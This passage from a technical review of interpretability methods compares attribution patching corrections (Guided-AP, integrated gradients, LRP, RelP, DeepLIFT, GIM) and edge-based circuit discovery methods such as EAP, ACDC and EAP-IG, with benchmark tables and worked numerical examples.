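5. Use the true effects for all 256 patched neurons, and add the median error to every other estimate.

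The median is safer than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. If five errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5, their absolute values sum to 5.8. Shifting all five estimates by the median of 0.2 reduces the sum to 5.0, but shifting by the mean of 1.16 raises it to about 7.7. The neuron with the error of 5 still needs its own exact patch.

The main experiment compares Guided-AP with a method that uses the same running time to run exact patches for the largest estimates and leaves the rest uncorrected. On three layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 14,336 neurons each, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on IOI, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. Each figure comes from 100 groups of prompts. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the same estimates against more precise measurements, the reductions shrank to between 10% and 23%. In Qwen3-32B, the reductions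 were 14% to 18%, from 10 to 40 groups per task.

They also timed the alternatives on 30 groups per task in Gemma-2-9B. The error here is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true effects:

| Method | IOI: error | IOI: seconds per layer | Factual: error | Factual: seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
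| One curvature step for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five curvature steps for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 | 1.76% | 169.2 |
| IG, four points, for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 73.8 | 1.76% | 73.3 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0% | 125.2 | 0% | 53.4 |

Five curvature steps for 256 neurons took longer than exactly patching all 14,336. The derivative methods also can't reduce the error much, because the other 14,080 neurons keep their plain estimates. Guided-AP does better because it adjusts those estimates too.

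Guided-AP's improvement is in the estimated sizes of thousands of mostly small effects. Guided-AP and the comparison method both found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. Guided-AP does little to reduce false negatives because it shifts the estimate for every unpatched neuron by the same amount. Their signed order doesn't change, so an important neuron with a near-zero estimate remains hard to distinguish from the others. Such a neuron has about a 1 in 220 chance of being in the random sample.

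The shift helps only if most errors have the same sign and are close enough together for 64 neurons to give a good estimate of the median. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in only about half of the prompt and layer combinations. The benefit of the shift must also outweigh the loss of exact patches on the largest estimates. Finally, the sample must be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on IOI in Gemma.

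The benefit also depends on how much accuracy a researcher needs. To bring the error on IOI below 1%, exact patches of the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds per layer, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, 32 exact patches were enough and took 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the 1% target, with an error of 1.20%.

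### Errors that recur across prompts

A head tends to have similar errors on different prompts of the same task, and a second version of Guided-AP uses this. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches on an initial set of prompts and averaged the errors for each head they measured. They then added that average to the head's mean estimate on 100 new groups of prompts, without making any exact patches on the new prompts.

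On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with uncorrected attribution patching. The exact patches covered only 13% and 18% of the heads, so a small number of heads must account for most of the error. Using the patches to correct the gradient estimates was 6 to 15 times more accurate than using them directly as estimates of the average effects.

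The method did not transfer to every task. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction increased the error by 52%. On subject–verb agreement, it brought no clear gain in either model. A correction reduces the error in a head's estimate only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.4, a correction of 0.3 leaves 0.1, but a correction of 0.9 leaves an error of 0.5 in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues think selection bias caused the failure on IOI. They had patched each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors there may not have been typical.

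Where the correction of average effects helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it must be used on about 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saves as much computation as the initial patches require. They also tried using the learned errors to choose which heads to patch on each new prompt. For an analysis of 10,000 prompts with 16 such patches per prompt, this reduced the error on IOI by 12% in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. For 100 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates was better in every setting.

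### Choosing a correction

For a shortlist of components, exact patches are the best use of extra computation, because each takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. Zhang and Wang recommend a single curvature step for models of 8 billion parameters or more, and either five steps or ten-point integrated gradients for smaller ones. The later timings make that advice hard to justify for isolated effects, since exact patching is faster.

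Extra gradients make more sense when a researcher wants to score every component in a large model but can run only a few passes. Joint integrated gradients take the same number of passes however many components move together, but they are suitable only if the researcher can accept shares of a joint effect as scores. Even two points can help. In the sigmoid example, averaging the slopes at the two ends gives −0.43, while a curvature step that also takes two backward passes gives −0.10.

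Guided-AP is suitable when a study can run a few hundred patches per layer and needs the sizes of many small effects, not just the top of the ranking. Its version for average effects needs at least several hundred prompts, plus a trial on separate prompts to check that the errors recur. For neurons scored after their activation function, the plain estimate may be good enough, since Zhang and Wang's curvature step reduced its error by only 2% to 7%. A study of a few prompts may not need an estimate if patching a full layer takes only one or two minutes, as in Gemma-2-9B.

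## Relevance propagation and the baseline its rules assume

Integrated gradients, curvature steps and Guided-AP all need extra gradients or extra patches. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps the single backward pass but changes the slopes inside it. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to score the pixels of images, and others have since adapted it to transformers. Its rules assume that the alternative to the present activation is zero. This avoids some of the errors that nonlinear functions cause in the gradient, but it causes difficulties when the baseline is a contrasting prompt.

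### Conservation of relevance

LRP starts by giving the output a relevance equal to its value, M. It then works backwards one layer at a time and divides each unit's relevance among its inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed. For a unit z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, the rule is

relevance passed to input i = (wᵢaᵢ / z) × relevance of z

If two inputs contribute 2 and 6 to z, and z has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive 1 and 3. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each. Each step only redistributes relevance, so the total is M in every layer. This property is called conservation. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) value it because it lets a researcher read each score as a part of the model's output.

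If the unit also has a bias of −4, then z is 4, the inputs now receive 2 and 6, and the remaining −4 belongs to the bias. The total is conserved only if the bias is counted as another input. Otherwise the bias absorbs relevance that never reaches the earlier layers.

To compare LRP with the gradient, we can write a component's relevance as a·ρ, where a is its activation and ρ is called the propagation coefficient. Substituting zρ for the relevance of z in the rule above gives input i the coefficient wᵢρ. The gradient passes through a linear step in the same way. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved that the two differ only at nonlinear functions, where LRP uses f(z)/z in place of the true slope f′(z). One can therefore run LRP as an ordinary backward pass with these slopes replaced.

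The ReLU function returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so f(z)/z and f′(z) are both 1 for positive z and both 0 for negative z. In a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, replacing f′(z) with f(z)/z therefore changes nothing, and LRP is the same as activation times gradient.

### Four rules for transformers

Transformers contain several operations that the basic rule doesn't cover. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) collects four rules from earlier work that restore conservation. Three of them "freeze" a quantity that depends on the input, meaning the backward pass treats it as a constant.

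The gradient through normalisation is zero in the direction of the current residual stream, so the relevance would vanish at this step. To prevent this, the rule treats the scale σ that divides the stream as a constant, as Nanda suggested for attribution patching. The slope is then 1/σ, and multiplying it by the stream gives the normalised vector.

**Activation functions.** GPT-2's neurons use GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is a gate that rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The rule treats the gate as a constant. At x = 1, the gate and the neuron's output are both 0.84, but the true slope is 1.08, so activation times gradient would pass back more relevance than the output contains.

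**Attention.** A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. The weights also depend on the input, but Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022 to freeze them, so that relevance goes only to the values and not to the queries and keys. This conserves total relevance but can hide important components. For example, the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small affect the answer by redirecting the attention of the name mover heads, and freezing the weights gives that route a slope of zero.

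When both factors of a product depend on the same activation, the gradient counts it twice. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an input X = 3 with a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, whose product is 180. The slope with respect to X is 4·15 + 12·5 = 120, so activation times gradient gives 360. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180. Qwen2 and Gemma-2 have similar products in their MLP layers, where one value computed from the residual stream multiplies, or gates, another.

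### A total measured from zero

The rules for activation functions, normalisation and products each replace a curve with the straight line from the origin to the current point. The line's slope is f(z)/z, which is the average slope of f as its input moves from zero to z if f(0) = 0. Multiplying this slope by z gives the full output, which is why total relevance is conserved.

A conserved total of M therefore describes a change from zero. The score a·ρ is (a − b)·ρ with b set to zero, so a component whose activation is zero receives no relevance, even when that zero affects the output. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP gives exactly the same scores as DeepLIFT, an attribution method with an explicit baseline, if that baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and its nonlinear functions all return zero for an input of zero.

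The rule fails when f(0) isn't zero. The sigmoid, for example, has σ(0) = 0.5, so at z = 0.01 the ratio f(z)/z is about 50, although the slope is 0.25. On image classifiers with sigmoid units, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP concentrated the scores on a few inputs and produced no meaningful attribution map.

The softmax in attention has the same problem, because scores of zero give equal weights, not weights of zero. Achtibat and colleagues therefore derived a separate rule from a Taylor expansion:

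relevance of a score = score × (relevance of its weight − weight × total relevance of all weights)

Suppose two positions have equal attention scores, so each has a weight of 0.5, and the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second 0. If both scores are 1, this rule gives them relevances of +0.5 and −0.5. If both scores are 0, it gives them relevances of 0. Adding the same constant to every score never changes the weights, but it can change the relevances, so the rule depends on an arbitrary zero point, just as activation times gradient does for a neuron with a constant offset.

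### DeepLIFT's chosen reference

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, which builds the baseline into the slopes. For a function f, its multiplier is

multiplier = (f(a) − f(b)) / (a − b)

When the sigmoid's input moves from 6 to −2, the multiplier is 0.88/8 = 0.11. Multiplying this by the input change of −8 gives −0.88, the exact change in output. The gradient at 6 gave an estimate of −0.02. The LRP slope at 6 is 0.998/6 = 0.166, which gives −1.33, a larger change than the sigmoid can produce.

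Multipliers combine along a route as gradients do, so one backward pass is enough after the model has run on both the actual input and the reference input. The reference run gives b for every unit. The scores add up to M(a) − M(b), whereas LRP's add up to M. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used zero for handwritten digits on a black background. For DNA sequences, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence.

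DeepLIFT estimates each input's share of a joint effect rather than the effect of patching that input alone. In one of Shrikumar and colleagues' examples, the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), which is the OR of two inputs, and both inputs are 1. Patching either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and both gradients are zero. When both inputs move from 0 to 1, the quantity inside the maximum falls by 2, from 1 to −1, and the maximum falls by 1, from 1 to 0. The multiplier is the ratio of these changes, ½, so each input gets a score of ½. Joint integrated gradients give the same scores but require computing several gradients.

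Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's results are usually close to those of integrated gradients, except in recurrent networks that multiply signals together. Their example is the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). When the inputs move from (0, 0) to (2, 1), each factor rises from 0 to 1, and so does the product. DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2, because the ordinary gradient of the product counts the joint change twice. A transformer multiplies signals in every attention layer, so DeepLIFT would need an additional rule there.

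### Relevance patching

Jafari and colleagues' method, relevance patching (RelP), keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient g with LRP's coefficient:

estimated effect of patching b in = (b − a)·ρ

The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, as attribution patching does. But the two parts of the formula now have different baselines, because b − a compares two prompts while the slopes inside ρ compare the current prompt with zero.

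If a single GELU neuron's input falls from 2 to −2, for example, its output changes by −2.00. The gradient predicts −4.34 and the frozen gate −3.91, so both are about twice too large. If the input instead rises from −2 to 2, the output changes by +2.00. The gradient predicts −0.34, which has the wrong sign, and the frozen gate predicts +0.09. Freezing the gate corrects the sign but still misses nearly all of the effect, because the backward pass keeps the gate at its value on the current prompt, where it is nearly closed. A DeepLIFT multiplier would be exact in both directions and would need no further forward pass, since RelP already runs both prompts.

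### What halving costs when the baseline is not zero

Neither Jafari and colleagues nor Edin and colleagues derive how the halving rule behaves under a non-zero baseline, but a single product is enough to work it out. Suppose two factors both equal 1 on the present prompt and s under the baseline. Their product falls from 1 to s², so the true difference is 1 − s². Each factor changes by 1 − s, and the product's slope with respect to each factor is 1, so the gradient estimate is 2(1 − s), which halving reduces to 1 − s.

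| Baseline value s of each factor | True difference | Gradient | Halving rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The halving rule gives 1/(1 + s) of the true difference, so it is exact at s = 0 and falls towards one half of the true difference as s approaches 1. The plain gradient gives twice the true difference at s = 0 and becomes nearly exact as s approaches 1. The two errors are equal in size at s = 0.5. Halving is therefore better when the contrasting prompt nearly removes a signal, and the plain gradient is better when the prompt changes it only a little.

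Both factors also have to depend on the component. If only one factor changes, the gradient is exact and the halving rule gives half the true difference at every s, including zero. Edin and colleagues call the correction "an oversimplification" because a head's output may feed a later head's queries much more than its keys.

This halving need not change how components rank. If every component's effect passes through the same number of products, and the factors change by similar proportions, all the scores shrink alike, so their order and their correlation with the true effects stay the same. The order can change when effects pass through different numbers of products. Suppose an early component has a true effect of 1 that passes through three gated MLPs, each near the worst case, and a late component has a true effect of 0.2 that reaches the output directly. Their scores are about 0.125 and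 0.2, so the late component wrongly ranks first. Comparisons are safer within a layer than across layers, although two heads in the same layer can still affect the output by different routes.

Without halving, each product can inflate the score of a component whose signal disappears on the other prompt by a factor of two, making it 1,024 times too large after ten products. Such routes could dominate the ranking, whereas halving at worst shrinks a route's score toward zero. This may be why halving helps in practice even where its assumption is false.

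An exact rule exists for a product when both runs are available. If the factors are x and y on the present prompt and x′ and y′ on the other, then

xy − x′y′ = (x − x′)·(y + y′)/2 + (y − y′)·(x + x′)/2

Each factor's slope is the average of the other factor over the two prompts. When x′ and y′ are zero, this average is y/2 or x/2, which is the halving rule. In the example with s, averaging gives exactly 1 − s². Like DeepLIFT, this method describes the full change in both factors from one prompt to the other, but a patch to one component may produce only part of that change.

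### How well RelP predicts patches

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. In each pair, the subject and the indirect object trade places. The researchers patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs exactly, then measured the Pearson correlation between the true effects and each estimate. In the table, AtP stands for plain attribution patching:

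| Model | MLP: AtP | MLP: RelP | Attention: AtP | Attention: RelP | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
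| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP improved the estimates for the residual stream and the MLP outputs in every model. For attention outputs, plain attribution patching already did well in most models, and RelP raised the correlation by more than 0.05 only in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B. RelP was slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. The correlations for Qwen2-7B, by far the largest model, stayed well below the others.

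Poor estimates for a single layer could explain the jump in correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. Suppose five layers have true effects of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the estimates are 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Only the first estimate is wrong, but the correlation is zero. The first MLP layer is the most likely cause, since Nanda found good estimates for every MLP layer in GPT-2 Small except that one. Jafari and colleagues' plots also show that attribution patching is unreliable there and that RelP does better. Their appendix gives no correlations with the first layer left out, so it isn't clear how much RelP helps with the rest.

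The appendix shows which rules each test used. Jafari and colleagues froze the normalisation scales and activation gates in all eight models. They halved products only in the gated MLPs of Qwen2 and Gemma2, because GPT-2 and Pythia have no gated MLPs. They didn't freeze attention weights or use any other special rule for attention in any model. The result for GPT-2 Large therefore tests neither halving nor frozen attention weights. It also doesn't depend on conservation, since ordinary gradients through the attention layers don't conserve relevance. Some of the improvement in the residual stream probably comes from the frozen normalisation scale alone, though Jafari and colleagues don't test the rules separately.

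The three models with halved products also had higher correlations under RelP, which is some evidence that halving doesn't do much harm with a non-zero baseline. But RelP also freezes the gates and scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of halving.

In a second experiment, Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find circuits of SAE features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with the SAEs of Marks and colleagues. The model has to choose the correct verb form, such as "has" over "have", when a phrase separates the subject from its verb. They built each circuit from 300 examples and tested it on 100 others. The circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten points, which need roughly ten times as many passes. When they used neurons instead of features, RelP's circuits were somewhat more faithful. The tests left out the first third of the model's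 layers, as Marks and colleagues had done, so they don't show how RelP performs in the early layers, where attribution patching is weakest.

Explaining half of the behaviour in that experiment took about 1,500 neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that roughly 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on the same benchmark, so the task alone doesn't determine the larger number.

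*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), another study of agreement, compared RelP more directly with integrated gradients. It used RelP to shortlist MLP neurons in Pythia-1B before testing them causally. RelP and integrated gradients with eight points shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and both placed all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35. Those 18 neurons aren't an independent check, because both methods helped choose the candidates, and a neuron that both missed could not have entered the circuit. The shortlist was also less stable further down. Two ways of crediting a neuron for effects that pass through later MLP layers shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

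### GIM and redundant attention

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), takes two of the LRP rules and adds a new treatment of the softmax. It differs from RelP at several steps:

| Step in the backward pass | RelP, as tested | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation scale | frozen | frozen |
| Gate inside the activation function | frozen | ordinary gradient |
| Product in a gated MLP | halved | halved |
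| Query–key and weight–value products | ordinary gradient | halved |
| Softmax | ordinary gradient | gradient at a higher temperature |

The change to the softmax deals with redundancy inside a head. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions with the same value. Lowering one attention score moves the weight to the other position, and the output hardly changes. Let sⱼ be the attention weight at position j and gⱼ the slope of M with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score at j is then

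sⱼ × [the sum over the other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)]

Every pair of positions with equal slopes contributes zero. If a head has scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, its weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. The gradient of the head's output with respect to the first score is 0.0045. Removing either of the first two positions lowers the output by about 0.01, but removing both lowers it by 0.99.

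GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged but recomputes the softmax in the backward pass after dividing the scores by a temperature of 2. This flattens the weights to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The same formula now gives 0.030, more than six times the earlier value, because the third position has enough weight for the first two positions' contributions to show. Edin and colleagues chose this modification by experiment, based on how well it approximated joint removal, rather than deriving it.

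GIM therefore estimates the effect of perturbing several attention scores together, whereas the small gradient was roughly accurate for perturbing one score alone. This may be why Zhang and Wang found that GIM poorly predicts the effects of patching single heads. Edin and colleagues say the right target depends on the causal question. They assume that every perturbation affects all the interacting scores, an assumption they call naive.

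Redundancy of this kind seems to be common. Edin and colleagues looked among the most influential 1% of attention weights for positions with nearly equal slopes. They found cases in every input, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The estimates at the higher temperature were closer to this joint effect than the ordinary gradient was.

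On the *MIB* benchmark, GIM had the highest CPR in 10 of 11 combinations of model and task. In the other, IOI in GPT-2, only exact patching of every edge did better. GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients, 0.93 for the plain linear estimate and 0.27 for a random ranking. This means that GIM's circuits had, on average, more than twice the full model's logit difference, because they kept the edges that favour the right answer and left out those that oppose it. On CMD, which penalises any departure from the full model, GIM was only about as good as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues object that CMD ignores the signs of the scores, so a method does worse for finding edges with a negative effect. The objection is fair, but GIM's high CPR shows only that it is good at separating helpful edges from harmful ones, and doesn't establish that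 its circuits behave like the model.

Edin and colleagues also removed GIM's changes one at a time, in a test that scored input tokens with a space character as the baseline. They measured the average share of the output lost as the highest-scoring tokens were replaced. On yes/no questions in Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.59 for the full method, 0.53 without the higher temperature, 0.37 without the frozen normalisation scale and 0.09 without halving. Across the other models and datasets, the temperature usually mattered least, and a few scores improved without it. Most of GIM's improvement therefore seems to come from the older LRP rules.

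Halving clearly helped here despite the non-zero baseline. But the test favours halving, because all the tokens enter at the bottom of the model and so their routes cross similar numbers of products. This isn't true of edges and heads at different depths, and Edin and colleagues did not repeat the test on circuits.

### The order of multiplication and leave-one-out

Halving has another weakness, which appears even when the baseline is zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores depend on the order in which a network multiplies. For example, the product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, halving splits the relevance of 24 equally between that intermediate result and the 4, so the 4 gets 12 and the 2 and the 3 get 6 each. If the network first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6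 each. Both networks compute the same function, so the different scores violate implementation invariance, the principle that equivalent networks should receive the same explanation. Setting any one of the three numbers to zero removes the whole 24, whichever order the network uses.

You and colleagues also tested AttnLRP, which splits products in this way, on two small image classifiers with the same weights. The classifiers multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders but gave the same outputs, because their attention had no softmax. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores. The softmax in standard attention means that queries must be multiplied by keys first, so a researcher who studies one transformer won't see two conflicting sets of scores. But the split between values, queries and keys still reflects the order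 of multiplication as well as what each contributes.

Their other experiment used leave-one-out as the standard, removing one token at a time and measuring the change in the output. BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once, was fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of short film reviews. AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the leave-one-out effects. Freezing the attention weights, which bypasses the softmax, raised this to 0.52. On longer reviews the gain was negligible, from 0.25 to 0.26. The improvement came mainly from the middle and later layers.

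AttnLRP did slightly better than freezing on one measure. When You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively from the short reviews, AttnLRP scored 0.83 for separating relevant from irrelevant tokens, against 0.79 for freezing. Integrated gradients showed almost no agreement with leave-one-out, scoring −0.05 on the short reviews and 0.00 on the long ones. Mismatched baselines may partly explain this. The experiment removed a token by masking it from attention, which rescales the weights on the remaining tokens. This is not equivalent to setting an activation to zero or replacing it with a value from another prompt.

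The result supports freezing attention when scoring the words of a short text, where most of a token's contribution may pass through the values. It doesn't apply to locating heads in a task such as IOI, where four of the heads with the largest effects act on the attention of other heads.

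## Finding circuits of heads, layers and edges

To describe a mechanism, researchers look for a circuit, which includes the edges between components and so shows which head passes information to which. A ranking of heads doesn't show this. Researchers score every edge, keep some, and test whether the resulting circuit still produces the behaviour when the rest of the model uses values from another prompt. A circuit can fail this test even if the score for each single edge is accurate.

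### Scoring an edge

Each component in a transformer reads the sum of the token embeddings and the outputs of all earlier components. An edge from a sender u to a receiver v is u's term in that sum. Patching the edge replaces this one term with its value from the other prompt, while every other component still reads u's present output. The receiver's input therefore changes by b_u − a_u, and the first-order estimate of the effect on M is

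score of edge u → v = (b_u − a_u)·g_v

Here a_u and b_u are the sender's outputs on the present prompt and the other prompt, and g_v is the gradient of M with respect to the receiver's input. Nanda described this estimate, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced a circuit search based on it, called edge attribution patching (EAP). All edges into a receiver share the same g_v, so EAP still needs only one backward pass.

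In the earlier example with M = e + l and l = 2e, the other prompt raises e from 0 to 1, and e as a whole scores 3. The edge from e to l scores 1 × 2 = 2 and the edge from e to the output scores 1 × 1 = 1, so these two scores divide the 3 between the two routes. The edge from l to the output also scores 2, but it carries the same effect as the edge from e to l, so adding the scores of consecutive edges would count that effect twice.

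Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each head's query, key and value inputs as separate. Exact patching would need one run per edge for every prompt pair.

### Choosing which edges to keep

The simplest rule keeps every edge whose score exceeds a threshold, or the n edges with the largest scores. Most researchers rank by absolute value so that the circuit also includes components that work against the right answer. Ranking by signed value gives a circuit that performs better but leaves those components out.

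Keeping only the edges that score above a threshold can leave some that don't connect to the output. Suppose the edge from head A to head B scores above the threshold, but every edge out of B scores below it. A's signal then stops at B. Researchers prune such edges by repeatedly deleting components that have no incoming or no outgoing edges. A greedy search avoids some of this problem by starting from the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that greedy search gave more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges.

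When a circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small was built from EAP's top 100 or 200 edges, so many of its heads had no inputs that pruning deleted the whole circuit.

### The comparison with ACDC

Before EAP, the standard automated search was ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. ACDC starts with the full model and works backwards from the output. It patches one edge at a time and leaves the patch in place if the metric hardly changes. Each test takes a forward pass, so a search over GPT-2 small takes tens of thousands of passes.

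Syed and colleagues compared the two methods on IOI, the greater-than task, and a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for each task by hand, and Syed and colleagues treated these circuits as correct. They varied each method's threshold and used the AUC to measure how well the method separated the circuit's edges from the rest.

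EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks and on average. ACDC had the highest AUC on the third task when it used KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's. EAP can't use that measure because the gradient of KL divergence is zero in the unpatched run.

EAP did well even though its scores were poor estimates of the exact patching effects. On the Python task, R² between the two was 0.27, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.53. The low slope comes mainly from scatter. A least-squares slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, and an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so that ratio is about 1. Syed and colleagues instead take the slope to mean that EAP doubles the true effects. EAP did overestimate the effects of some edges, especially edges from the token embeddings.

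Finding a known circuit is easier than estimating effects, because the circuit's edges only have to stand out from the rest. On IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit scored beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues also found that, in the Python task, running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone.

Syed and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-built circuit is a doubtful standard, because the people who built it may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones. Tasks that nobody has studied have no hand-built circuit to compare with.

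### Faithfulness

Faithfulness tests a circuit against the model itself. The researcher runs the clean prompt but sets the input of each component v to

sum over edges u → v of: u's current output if the edge is in the circuit, b_u if it isn't

Here b_u is the sender's output on the corrupted prompt. The current output may differ from the clean one, since u's own inputs may include corrupted terms. *MIB* defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

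f(C) = (M(C) − M(∅)) / (M(full model) − M(∅))

where ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every edge carries its corrupted value. The score is 0 if the circuit does no better than the corrupted run and 1 if it matches the full model. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer.

A faithfulness score depends on the baseline as much as a relevance score does. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 and a circuit reaches 2.1. If the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, M(∅) is about −3.5, so the faithfulness is about 5.6/7 = 0.8. If the corrupted prompt replaces the repeated name with a third one, as in the IOI test of Hanna and colleagues, M(∅) is near 0, and the same logit difference of 2.1 gives a faithfulness of about 2.1/3.5 = 0.6.

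### Gradients along the input path

Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG to deal with flat gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradient at the receiver:

score of edge u → v = (b_u − a_u)·(average of g_v over the m blended runs)

The paper uses m = 5, so the method needs about five times as many backward passes as EAP. The method can also use KL divergence, because its gradient isn't zero on the blended inputs.

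EAP-IG averages gradients as integrated gradients does, but its scores are not guaranteed to add up to the total change in M. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradient at each point by the distance the activation moves there. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total distance, which is correct only if the activation moves at a constant rate as the embeddings blend. Suppose the sender's output is t², where t is the fraction of the way between the prompts, and M is the square of that output. M rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient 2t² averages 2/3, so the edge scores about 0.67 even with unlimited points.

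A variant that moves the activations themselves in a straight line avoids this but takes longer in deeper models. EAP-GP, a later method, uses the gradients to choose a path that avoids regions where M is flat. The benchmark results discussed below don't include EAP-GP, so we can't compare it with the other methods on equal terms.

Hanna and colleagues tested circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They aimed to recover at least 85% of the behaviour with 1% to 2% of the edges.

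| Task | EAP and EAP-IG | Exact patching of each edge |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Both level off at about 0.6 with the logit difference | Quickly passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | Both pass 0.8 | Better up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher in small circuits | No clear lead |
| Country of a capital | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher at every size | No clear lead |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP near 0 until 1,000 edges; EAP-IG far higher | Avoids EAP's failure |
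| Category of a word | EAP about 0.5 at 2,000 edges; EAP-IG with KL divergence about 1 | Lower than EAP-IG with KL divergence |

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. On subject-verb agreement, EAP underestimated the importance of the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the model needs. Attribution patching's estimates for whole components were also worst at that layer.

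### Agreement with a known circuit

The failure on agreement shows how overlap and faithfulness can differ. Overlap counts all edges equally, so a circuit with nearly every edge of the correct one scores high. Its faithfulness can still be 0 if the missing edge carries everything downstream.

Rankings can mislead in the same way. On all six tasks, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects, and EAP's correlation was lower. But when Hanna and colleagues compared the full rankings of edges, EAP's order was closer to the exact one. EAP-IG's order was closer only among roughly the top 50 edges. EAP-IG still built better circuits, because most edges hardly matter.

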